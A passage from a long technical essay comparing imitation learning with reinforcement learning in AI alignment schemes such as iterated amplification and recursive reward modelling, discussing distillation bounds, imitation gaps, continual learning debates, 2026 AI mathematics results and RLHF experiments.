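Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" because, it says, low KL always means that the teacher would be likely to behave the same way. That describes a nearly perfect copy well, but the robot in Christiano's example can't get its reverse KL below 3.00, and it reaches that minimum by always failing. On-policy distillation would therefore train it to always fail. The company also notes that reverse-KL methods select among behaviours the student already produces, so it starts with ordinary imitation to add new ones.

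An example in the post shows another difference between matching and rating. A student had to work out how many ice cubes were in a frying pan. The right answer was zero, since ice melts, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which could solve the problem, heavily penalized the words where the student's reasoning first went wrong. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the preceding text. An overseer who rated the whole response would have marked it wrong.

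A stronger teacher can also make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL and trained it to match its own earlier version. It lost almost exactly what it had gained. When they repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to the same level. They concluded that the student was replacing its own patterns of thinking with the teacher's, and that the teacher's score didn't predict the result.

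This is the closest these experiments come to the block-stacking robot. Through RL, the small model had learned a way of reasoning that worked for it, and it lost this when trained to match a better model. This doesn't prove a capacity limit, though, since a larger student might have lost its gains too. Li and colleagues also found that students gained much more from teachers improved by further RL than from teachers that shared the student's training pipeline. In those cases RL produced the new ability, and imitation then transferred it.

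Unlimited data wouldn't remove the problem. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, studied students that may be unable to represent their teacher. Their guarantees bound the trained student's reverse KL by

C₁ × (the lowest reverse KL any available student can reach) + C₂ × log(N/δ)/T,

where N is the number of available students, T the number of training episodes and δ the permitted chance of failure. The second term shrinks to zero as T grows. The first does so only if some available student can match the teacher exactly.

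Their strongest assumption also excludes the slow robot. It sets a finite limit on how many times more likely any student can be than the teacher to produce a given sequence of actions. The person never stacks slowly, so no finite limit holds for a robot that does. The theory deals with students that can do part of what their teacher does, so it doesn't cover a robot that needs to do something its teacher never does.

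Liu and colleagues found a separate fault in common training objectives. In their example, a bad student often reaches a situation that a good student would handle poorly but rarely reach. Training that compares the two using the bad student's attempts makes the good one look worse and may keep the bad one. Reweighting the data by how often each student would reach the situation corrects this.

### When the teacher sees more than the student

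A student of any size can also fail to copy its teacher because it lacks information the teacher has. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) called this the "imitation gap" in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The teacher can see through the boxes and always picks the right one. The student can't, but it can lift a lid before it chooses, for a penalty of 0.1.

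The teacher never lifts a lid, so a student that copies it never does either. The student sees the teacher pick left and right equally often, so the best copy does the same and averages 0.5. With RL, the student can learn to lift a lid first, which earns 0.9. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable", because a student that copies it can learn only the average of its actions.

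*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error that remains under forward KL. The bound is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and what only the teacher sees, which measures how much the hidden information reveals about the action. In the boxes example, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, however large the student is.

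Their experiments used one language model as both student and teacher, but showed a reference solution only to the teacher. They cut off the student's attempts at mathematics problems and let the model continue from there. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it, compared with 99% and 95% when the original attempt had been correct. The teacher's advantage was therefore larger on the attempts that had gone wrong, which were also the ones where the student was least able to imitate it.

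Training the student to match this teacher raised average scores by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion. A growing imitation gap can't fully explain the decline, because the teacher's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 points to 17 between the first two sizes. Hossain and colleagues instead attribute the decline to the roughly 70% of training that still took place on attempts that never reached a correct answer. When they trained mostly on successful attempts and replaced the reference solution with another of the model's own attempts, the gains were 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes.

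Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, compared copying with RL on simulated walking robots. The expert saw the robot's full state, while the student saw only recent observations. As they added noise to the motors, copying became less competitive with RL. They explain this with a theoretical model in which copying can match RL when movements are predictable, but can have an error that never disappears when movements are random. Copying an expert trained with extra motor noise could also work better than copying one trained for the actual conditions. *RAIL* (2026) goes further by letting the teacher act only on information that the student can also recover. Both results support Dai's idea of adapting the teacher to the learner.

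Iterated amplification needn't have an imitation gap of this kind. The overseer's helpers are copies of the model and work from the question she received, so a large enough successor could in principle work out their answers itself. If the overseer isn't still learning as she works, what she knows from experience is the same for every question, and the model can learn it from her demonstrations. A gap appears if she consults a database or runs an experiment that the model has no access to. Designers can then give the model the same access and train it to copy her lookups as well as her answers.

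### Does "unlimited computation" include unlimited size?

If it does, Christiano's objection is much weaker. For a finite set of questions and any fixed number of rounds, some finite model can copy a consistent overseer exactly. In the worst case, the model is a table with one row per question. For 100-character questions, that is 27^100 rows, the same number as in Saunders's search. Busbridge and colleagues build the same idea into their formula by requiring that an infinitely capable student be able to match any teacher, though their experiments couldn't test this limit.

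However, designers must fix the number of rounds before making the model large enough. If they fix the model's size first and keep amplifying, the overseer can become too complex for the model to copy. Hubinger's route to HCH explicitly requires an infinitely large model, and Saunders's condition of perfect distillation implicitly requires the model to grow as needed. If the model does grow as needed, the two versions perform the same tasks, as long as the model also has access to all the information the overseer uses.

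With a fixed model size and unlimited training, the two versions can produce different results. In the example with answers A, B and C, the model with a single adjustable number ends with an average rating of 0.60 if it imitates an overseer who always answers B, and about 0.65 if it is trained with REINFORCE.

Even here, imitation can do as well as RL if the overseer is given the right instructions. If she gives the three answers in the proportions that REINFORCE reached, the model can copy her exactly and gets the same average rating as with RL. In general, if she behaves like the best model of the permitted size, perfect training will reproduce that model. But she has to know what that model would do on every question, because one set of parameters produces all the answers, and changing one answer may spoil another. An unlimited tree of people could find this out by trying every setting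 of the parameters. Her helpers, though, are models of the permitted size, so she may be unable to do this search.

RL doesn't require her to know any of this, because the training algorithm searches the network's settings while she only rates the answers. RL can't remove the limit on the network's size, but if she can still rate reliably and training finds the best settings, it makes the best use of that size. Dai's trial-and-error teaching would give an imitation overseer some of the same knowledge. She would have to search for lessons the model can learn as well as answers she approves of, and she could test each lesson only by training the model on it.

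## Tasks that depend on facts or skills learned by trial

An unlimited tree of people can compute the consequences of what the overseer knows, for example by checking every proof up to any given length. It can't work out the code of a lock that nobody in the tree has touched, because the code doesn't follow from what the overseer knows. If the lock has 1,000 possible codes, nothing the people know favours one over another, and adding more people doesn't help because they all know the same things.

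RL amplification does no better if the overseer rates codes by thinking about them. She gives every code the same rating, say 0.001, its chance of being right. No rating is above the average, so REINFORCE has an average gradient of zero and the model learns nothing about the lock, however long it trains. If a motor instead tries each code the model samples, and the reward is 1 when the lock opens and 0 otherwise, the model will eventually sample the correct code, 427, and the reward will make it more probable.

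The training algorithm is the same whether the reward comes from an overseer thinking about the answer or from trying the answer. But only a reward based on trying it can contain a fact the overseer couldn't have worked out.

The number of steps in a task doesn't determine whether it depends on facts learned by trial. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself uses only the rules of chess, so an overseer with unlimited computation could work out everything it learns. Trying one code takes a single step but reveals a new fact, whether the code works. In Saunders's Atari puzzle, an overseer who has the game's program can calculate where a shot will land, but one who has never seen the game needs somebody to play it.

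### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a scheme in which the system being trained can try things out. An agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a computer, and a user gives feedback on what happened. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the user's feedback. At the same time, RL trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. The user doesn't have to judge every attempt, which would rarely be practical because an agent may need weeks of play to learn one Atari game.

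She also doesn't have to know which actions led to a good result. Working that out is called credit assignment, and Leike and colleagues leave it to the agent. Vika (2018) announced the proposal in *New safety research agenda* and mentioned earlier work in which researchers used people's preferences to teach agents to do a backflip. A person can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip without knowing how much force each joint should apply. The agent finds the forces by trial and error.

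When results are too complicated for a user to judge alone, she first trains an agent on simpler tasks. That agent helps her judge the next agent's work, and the next agent then helps her judge a third. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, she would have to read a whole novel to give each reward. An assistant could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing the book. The scheme assumes that evaluating work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues admit that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, but think it would hold if the agent also had to explain its answer.

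A reader of Vika's post pictured an agent splitting 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into two smaller sums. Jan Leike replied that this described imitating expert reasoning, which is a different method from recursive reward modelling. In recursive reward modelling, people decompose only the evaluation. For example, one agent might propose a plan and another might point out its greatest weakness, which the user then considers when judging the plan.

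Leike and colleagues illustrate expert reasoning by asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask for the population, the number of pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long shops store them. If six million Danes each eat two pineapples a year and shops store them for a week, the estimate is about 230,000. A model that imitates the expert can learn to give this estimate in one call. But if Danes actually eat five a year, further subquestions won't correct the error unless someone in the tree knows the true figure or can look it up.

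Recursive reward modelling can bring in facts learned by trial if the reward depends on something that actually happens. In another of the proposal's examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent helps the user review it. The experiments may surprise everyone involved. But in Leike's example of the plan and its weakness, nobody has to carry out the plan, so the user's verdict may reflect only what she and her assistant could work out beforehand.

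Trials can also help when the overseer doesn't understand a proposal. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, imagines an AI system that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A learned imitation of its supervisor can't evaluate the idea, because the supervisor doesn't know what the words mean. One commenter suggested rewarding the system for explanations clear enough that the simulated supervisor could rerun the experiments. She could then check whether the concept worked, even though she might never have thought of it herself.

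Leike and colleagues describe their scheme as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation, and Christiano agreed that it fits his framework. Christiano had suggested in a comment on Saunders's post that the overseer could evaluate answers with an assistant she can interact with, "in which case it's generic RL". Shah took him to mean recursive reward modelling.

If the overseer can ask follow-up questions, the assistant's early answers affect her later questions, and training has to determine which answers led to a good evaluation. That makes the problem ordinary RL, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will learn new facts. If the assistant can only talk to the overseer, it learns only from what she already knows or can work out. Running a test between her questions can give it a result that neither of them could have predicted.

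### An overseer who runs the trials

Imitation matches reinforcement learning once the imitated overseer can try the lock herself. She tries codes until one opens it, answers "427", and the model copies her. This is the same as Saunders's search, except that a physical trial replaces the rating.

The same approach works for RL in general. An RL algorithm is a list of instructions to choose an action, observe the reward, adjust some numbers, and repeat. The overseer and her helpers can follow those instructions, keep the numbers in their notes, and answer as the finished policy would. A perfect imitator of this overseer gives the same answers as the model that RL would have trained.

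One of Saunders's sample questions asks for the probability that some event will happen tomorrow. An overseer might believe the answer is 0.7 when events of this kind happen on only 40% of days. If she rates forecasts by her own judgment, RL teaches the model to say 0.7. If the penalty is instead the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.33. A forecast of 0.4 has the lowest possible average, 0.24, so RL moves the model towards 0.4. But an overseer who has kept a record of past outcomes would write 0.4 herself, and imitation would teach the model that.

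Leike and colleagues object that even a perfect imitator can do only as well as its source, and that demonstrations leave credit assignment to the user. This is a good objection when the user demonstrates what she already knows how to do. But with unlimited computation, she can do the credit assignment too. To demonstrate the backflip, she and her helpers would have to do something like the robot's whole training run by hand, then use the controller they found. This would move the RL inside the overseer, as Saunders did with the search.

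Computation can't replace trials. If a city's transit system takes ten years to produce one result, both versions have to wait ten years for it, and a fair comparison has to give them the same number of results. An overseer who can think for as long as she likes might even make better use of those results than RL would. Suppose a lock has three ten-digit dials, each of which clicks at the right digit. She can set them one at a time in at most 30 tries, while a model that starts by guessing uniformly, and is rewarded only when the lock opens, needs 1,000 tries on average to find the code once. RL could reward the clicks too, but only if someone thinks to include them in the reward.

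A model that has learned that one lock's code is 427 can't use that number to open the next lock, however it learned it. To open new locks, it needs access to them and a method of trying codes and noting the results. Imitation can teach this method if the overseer demonstrates her trials as well as her final answer, just as a model can learn to copy her database lookups. For a lock, the model only has to keep a list of the codes it has tried. Learning a profession is harder to reduce to a list, because years of practice change how a person understands the problems. Byrnes doubts that imitation can pass on this kind of learning.

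### Copying a learner

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, has always been sceptical of iterated amplification. In March 2026 he published part of his case separately, arguing that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning.

Byrnes gives the example of a deep Q-network, an RL system, learning the Atari game Breakout. It starts with random weights and improves over a million iterations. Suppose we train a transformer to predict its moves throughout this process, then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes accepts that imitation can capture a snapshot of a learner, so the transformer might play well. But he doesn't think it would keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies absent from its training data, as the original could. The original improves because training keeps changing its weights, whereas the frozen transformer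 would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates using only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it processes its input.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would identify the Q-network's learning algorithm and run it. Real transformers are limited to the computations their architecture allows. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run those steps, and that a system that runs them is no longer doing imitation learning.

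In amplification, distillation may lose some of the demonstrator's abilities. A language model may imitate a person as they are today, or after a month of studying category theory, but Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate how that person learns well enough to spend years building a new field. HCH partly reduces this problem because each person in it works for only an hour or a day. Byrnes thinks future models might reproduce what a group of geniuses could do in a minute, though not in a century. But the people in HCH then have to use messages to pass along everything a century of study would teach.

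Byrnes's argument doesn't favour RL amplification, because he thinks a frozen model has the same limit even if it was trained with RL. He thinks real continual learning needs a program that keeps changing the weights. Both versions of iterated amplification change the weights between rounds. By his definition, a system that repeatedly trains on its own outputs counts as continual learning, but he doubts that such a loop would let language models invent useful new concepts. When a commenter asked why not, he declined to argue the point and said that time would tell.

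### Can written notes replace new weights?

Several readers replied that a model can leave itself notes, such as where to look the next time it meets a certain bug. Each word it writes becomes input for the next, so it can reason through more steps over a long text than the network can carry out while producing one word. One commenter added that RL could train models to write notes they can use later.

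*Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly describes newer models as much better at using written memories, though Kimi K2.5 still treats irrelevant notes as important. It expects this kind of learning to become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that continual learning may be easier than it seems.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication, but it processes the books with the same weights each time it produces a word. He thinks its own notes wouldn't help, because they would just be more text it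 can't follow. A person with the same books would learn as she read and start to understand them after some weeks.

The commenter wasn't convinced. He thought a model might write an explanation of matrices suited to its own network, so that the early layers could process the idea quickly and leave the later layers free to work on eigenvectors. He agreed that current models are bad at writing such explanations, and said he had become a little less confident that one exists.

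During this exchange, Byrnes conceded that a language model can, in a trivial sense, do anything through its context window, because it can emulate a Turing machine without understanding what the machine is doing. He called this unrealistic and irrelevant to alignment.

Saunders's claim requires only that a model can reproduce the Q-network's training one step at a time. The training is a computer program, and the network's weights are numbers that the model can write down. An overseer can carry out one step of the program and pass the result to a helper, as in Hubinger's proofs, and the model can learn to imitate the overseer. If the model has the game or can play it, then with unlimited computation and memory it can reproduce the whole training run, including strategies the Q-network hasn't found yet. Without the game, even a perfect emulation can't determine how the game would respond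 to a new move.

Byrnes understandably doesn't take this seriously as engineering. He describes AlphaZero as a network with 30 million weights that repeats its cycle of play and training 50 million times. Writing every weight to five digits after each cycle would take 7.5 × 10¹⁵ digits. At a thousand digits a second, the writing would take almost 240,000 years, not counting time for the arithmetic.

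Emulation would also undermine one reason for using imitation, that a model that copies people should behave as they do. Byrnes imagines a Pac-Man player trained on people who were kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by RL to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind. A model that faithfully emulated each step of this learning would also stop being kind. Byrnes expects systems built by iterated amplification to be too weak to matter much to the risks of superintelligence, and a proof about unlimited computation doesn't address that expectation.

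There may be more practical ways to copy a learner. Another researcher proposed using imitation to train a model that changes its weights as it works, so that it learns the way a person does. Byrnes accepted this in principle, provided that designers first write down a family of learning algorithms that includes the person's. Imitation could then find the right one. On a much smaller scale, one commenter trained a recurrent network to copy a standard algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The training covered 50 plays, and the commenter reported that the network kept learning up to the 100th.

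Byrnes also proposed a larger test of his claim. Researchers would stop AlphaZero's chess training at an Elo rating of 2500, the strength of a grandmaster, train a transformer on the record of its progress, and see whether the transformer could reach 3500 with its weights frozen. He had read three papers that claimed to teach models to learn by imitation, and wasn't persuaded that any had produced a student that went beyond what its teacher had shown it. A commenter who had offered one paper as a counterexample admitted misreading one of its graphs, but still thought, with less confidence, that another graph showed real learning.

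### New concepts, and the mathematics of 2026

Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra is part of his wider view that language models are good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new ones. In the same discussion, he said that mathematicians seemed to agree.

AI systems then solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

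The quasi-Riemann proof supports part of what Byrnes said. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". So a model can do extraordinary mathematics with existing concepts, and a lack of new ones may limit it much less than Byrnes's examples suggest.

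Nobody can yet classify the proof of the full hypothesis in this way. It consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge himself considered it unreadable. The proof may contain a new concept. So large a proof must also include many definitions and intermediate results that the model had to use correctly, which seems hard to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that models fail when their context fills with unfamiliar, interlocking material. But most of those definitions and results could be routine. De Toffoli and Duede complain that AI proofs give people no understanding, but that is a separate question from whether the model needed new ideas to find them.

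Claude also had human help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Byrnes's prediction, by contrast, was about models left alone for the equivalent of a century.

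These results provide little evidence about imitation or RL separately, because the models had trained with both. A version trained only by imitation might have failed, or might have succeeded with more computation. The results also don't show how well either method works when facts are missing, since a proof needs no observations of the world. A program such as Lean can check each step, and an imitation overseer could run that program too.

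The linear algebra experiment would be more informative if researchers ran it on two models trained on the same filtered data, one by imitation alone and the other by both imitation and RL. If both models failed with frozen weights and succeeded once their weights could change, Byrnes would be right that changing the weights is what matters, and the choice between imitation and RL would matter little.

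## What changes when computation is limited

Saunders expected that when computation is limited, imitation would learn faster if the demonstrations were good, and REINFORCE would learn faster if they were poor or hard to copy. A model that learns from good demonstrations doesn't have to explore, and it may also behave less surprisingly because it uses only processes that people have shown it. He gave no figures, but some follow from the softmax formulas.

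### An answer the model almost never gives

Suppose a model gives the best answer to a question with probability one in a million and spreads the rest thinly over many other answers. The overseer rates the best answer 1 and everything else 0. If she writes out the best answer as a demonstration, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that answer's logit is about 1. The average REINFORCE gradient with respect to the same logit is about one millionth.

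REINFORCE reaches that average by taking the same step as imitation on the few samples that contain the best answer and no step on the rest. If each step raises the score by 1, it multiplies the answer's odds by about 2.7, and either method needs about 14 steps to give the answer a probability of about one half. Imitation can take all 14 steps using one written answer. REINFORCE needs about a million samples before its first step, another 370,000 before its second and another 135,000 before its third, or roughly 1.6 million for all 14. At a lower learning rate, where each step raises the score by 0.1, the total is about 10.5 million samples.

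Imitation's advantage depends on the overseer being able to supply the answer without searching for it. If she has to look for it among the model's own samples, as Saunders's overseer does, she must first rate about a million candidates, as many as REINFORCE needs for its first success. She only has to search once, though, because she can keep the answer she finds and train the model on it repeatedly. Plain REINFORCE discards each sample after one update, so it must wait to sample the answer again.

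Demonstrations are especially valuable when answers are long. If a model picks the right word 90% of the time, it writes a 100-word answer without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts, and every further word makes success rarer. Copying doesn't have to suffer in this way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations a learner needs doesn't depend on the length of the task. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, some available model must match the expert exactly, and the model must use the same parameters at every step. The copy's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most about

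R × log(N)/n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, N the number of candidate models and n the number of demonstrations. With a billion candidates and a total reward between 0 and 1, around 2,100 demonstrations bring the shortfall to about 1%, give or take a constant factor. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to copy. Their results for language generation mostly agreed but were less clear-cut.

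### Summarising novels by parts

Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it, and researchers call this kind of difference the generation–verification gap. When people's time is scarce, the gap is a reason to have them rate answers instead of writing them. But it isn't an argument for RL in particular, since an overseer can also use ratings to choose an answer for the model to imitate.

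*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) measured how useful ratings and demonstrations were on a task that people can barely supervise unaided. The OpenAI team, which included Christiano and Leike, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised them. It then summarised groups of those summaries until one summary covered the book. A person who had to write or judge a higher-level summary read only the summaries below it. These served the same purpose as the helpers' answers in iterated amplification, and the team described its method as a version of that scheme with a fixed decomposition. Asking people to read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per piece of training data.

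The summariser first learned to imitate summaries that people had written of the opening passages. People then compared pairs of its own summaries, and RL trained it against a reward model fitted to their choices. Each reward applied only to the summary that received it, not to others in the tree. Once the lowest level looked reasonable, the team moved up to the next.

In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The RL models did significantly better than the imitation model at 175 billion parameters, and their advantage was smaller at 6 billion. Over 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6, as did some human-written summaries, but its average score was still far below the human average.

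The RL models had an advantage in this test because they had used much more data, so the team ran a fairer test on the opening passages with a 6-billion-parameter model. RL with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitation with 10,000 demonstrations. RL with 10,000 of each was clearly better than imitation with 20,000 demonstrations. It also took about two thirds of the labour, because a comparison took only a third as long to collect as a demonstration. Demonstrations were a good way to start, but after the first 10,000 or so, the team gained more from collecting comparisons.

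Training worked less well at the upper levels of the tree. Training on the whole tree brought no improvement over training on its first branch, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suspected that mistakes accumulated from one level to the next, and that every change to the model also changed the summaries it would later have to summarise. The decomposition also caused errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the heroine for her hand in a dance, and the model, which couldn't see the rest of the chapter, reported a marriage proposal. Neither imitation nor RL can correct that from the passage alone. The team also never distilled the tree into a single model that reads a whole book, so the experiment compares the two training signals within a tree but provides little evidence about repeated amplification.

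### Why a detour through ratings can help

The advantage of RL in such experiments is puzzling in theory, because all of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from their comparisons, and the samples drawn during RL add no human judgement. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why developers shouldn't skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

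*Offline* and *online* training can both start from the assumption that a person prefers answer X to answer Z with probability σ(r(X) − r(Z)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Offline training replaces r(X) with log p(X), the model's log-probability of the answer, and adjusts the model to predict the comparisons as well as possible. Online training fits a separate r, then uses RL to maximise the average reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers. The optimum of that RL problem gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r(X). If r(X) equals log p(X) for some available model, then e^r(X) is p(X), and RL returns the model that offline training would have found directly.

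The proof requires that both stages reach their exact optimum, that the reward functions the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities of the available language models, and that there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A second theorem allows such a penalty if the best possible model is among those available. Neither theorem depends on the amount of data.

This supports Saunders's conclusion for a slightly different pair of methods. Offline training here uses comparisons instead of demonstrations, although Swamy and colleagues say similar arguments cover demonstrations too. The entropy bonus also changes which policy is optimal. With ratings of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 for answers A, B and C, the optimal policy gives B only 44% of the probability, while RL without the bonus would give B 100%.

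In practice the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues used both to train Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. The human comparisons and the optimiser, direct preference optimisation (DPO), were the same for both, so only the training pairs differed. For online training, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the language model trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, consistently rated the summaries from online training higher. A round of online training even improved a model that had already finished offline training, with no new human data.

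They examined five possible explanations:

| Possible reason for the online advantage | Test or argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the model's own answers is worth more | The reward model's labels add no human information, and one could in principle find the optimum without sampling | No mechanism found, but no separate experiment |
| Offline training strays too far from the starting model | Both methods used the same penalty for straying | The advantage remained |
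| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Added prompts to nearly triple the online data | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models can use more varied data | Drew all the training answers from one model, with GPT-4o as labeller | Online training still improved on offline training |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Compared reward models with models fitted directly to the preferences | True, but they also did better on familiar answers, which needs its own explanation |

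Their explanation is the generation–verification gap, meaning that checking a solution can be simpler than producing one. Suppose a program has to learn to get through a maze. It can learn what counts as success from some examples of paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to learn the route directly, it has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, a reward model may find the right rule from data that doesn't show a directly trained model which way to turn at many junctions. RL then has to consider only the models that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set.

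Two findings about summaries fit this account and suggest that judging a summary is a simpler skill than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the summariser chose among its summaries nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

They then tried to remove the gap in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. In one test, they limited summaries to two words, which made writing one hardly harder than judging it. Online training then improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In another test, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A model has to know the reference to rate a summary this way, and if it knows the reference, it can copy it. In this test, online training brought no improvement, while another pass of offline training helped slightly.

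The hypothesis predicted both results, which none of the five rival explanations did, but the evidence is still indirect. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind, and a reward model that had failed to learn ROUGE-L would have been useless for RL whatever the reason. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

### Reinforcement learning that approaches likelihood

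Part of the difference between the methods comes from the objective. For a question whose answers are either right or wrong, let p be the model's *pass rate*, the probability that one attempt succeeds. RL maximises the average of p over questions, and likelihood training maximises the average of log p. Both averages are highest when every attempt succeeds, so the two objectives have the same optimum for a model that can achieve this. A less capable model may have to trade success on some questions for success on others, and the optimum can then depend on the objective. For example, pass rates of 1 and 0.01 on two questions give a slightly higher average of p than 0.5 and 0.5, but the even split gives a much higher average of log p.

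*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a family of objectives between the two, called MaxRL. It starts from the series

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, since making 1 − p small is the same as making p large. MaxRL keeps the first N terms when the model makes N attempts at each question. Its gradient for a question is the ordinary RL gradient multiplied by

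(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p.

| Pass rate | Weight in RL | MaxRL, 16 attempts | MaxRL, 128 attempts | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 14.9 | 72.4 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 1,000,000 |

Increasing the number of attempts changes the objective that MaxRL optimises, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise in the gradient estimate. MaxRL's weight cannot exceed the number of attempts, so with few attempts it doesn't solve the problem of learning an answer that the model produces once in a million tries.

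MaxRL changes one divisor in REINFORCE. REINFORCE adds up the log-probability gradients of the correct attempts and divides by the total number of attempts, whereas MaxRL divides by the number of correct ones. If two attempts out of 16 succeed, MaxRL's step is eight times as large. If none succeeds, that question produces no update. The practical version also subtracts an average to reduce noise and skips questions with no success, which removes one term of the series. Imitation would use the same average gradient over correct attempts if those attempts were demonstrations, so with unlimited sampling this kind of RL becomes imitation of the model's own successes.

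The first experiment used ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, because exact likelihood training is possible there. REINFORCE made little progress from its low starting accuracy, even with many guesses per picture. With enough guesses, MaxRL closely followed the likelihood-trained classifier. In the second experiment, a small transformer learned to solve mazes from a set of one million. MaxRL did better with four attempts per maze than RLOO, a standard relative of REINFORCE, did with 128.

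The gains on language models were smaller. MaxRL was compared mainly with GRPO, a popular RL method that judges each attempt against the average of its group and divides by the group's spread. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, a 360-million-parameter model trained with MaxRL improved more slowly at first than models trained with the other methods, but overtook them after about 30 passes through the data. For two Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. With a perfect way of checking answers, a user would have needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples from the MaxRL models to match GRPO's success rate.

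All these tasks had right-or-wrong rewards. An overseer who rates answers 0.6 or 0.9 could set a pass mark, but training would then ignore differences between passing answers. Exact likelihood is also not always the best target on a finite budget. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) extends the family beyond likelihood, so that rare successes count even more, and shows that the best choice depends on how success is measured and how noisy the updates are. In a more extreme version (γ = 2 in the paper's notation), a single success in 32 attempts has 16.5 times the weight that MaxRL would give it, so one lucky attempt can dominate the update.

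### Training on the answers that pass

Developers can also explicitly train a model to imitate its own successes. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as in STaR, a program discards the model's wrong answers, and the model learns from the rest by ordinary imitation. This is the version of Saunders's searching overseer that needs the fewest resources, with an automatic check in place of the overseer's rating.

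Imitation sometimes does about as well as RL. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which trains only on correct samples, was competitive with GRPO and PPO, two standard RL methods. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to ignoring questions on which every attempt fails.

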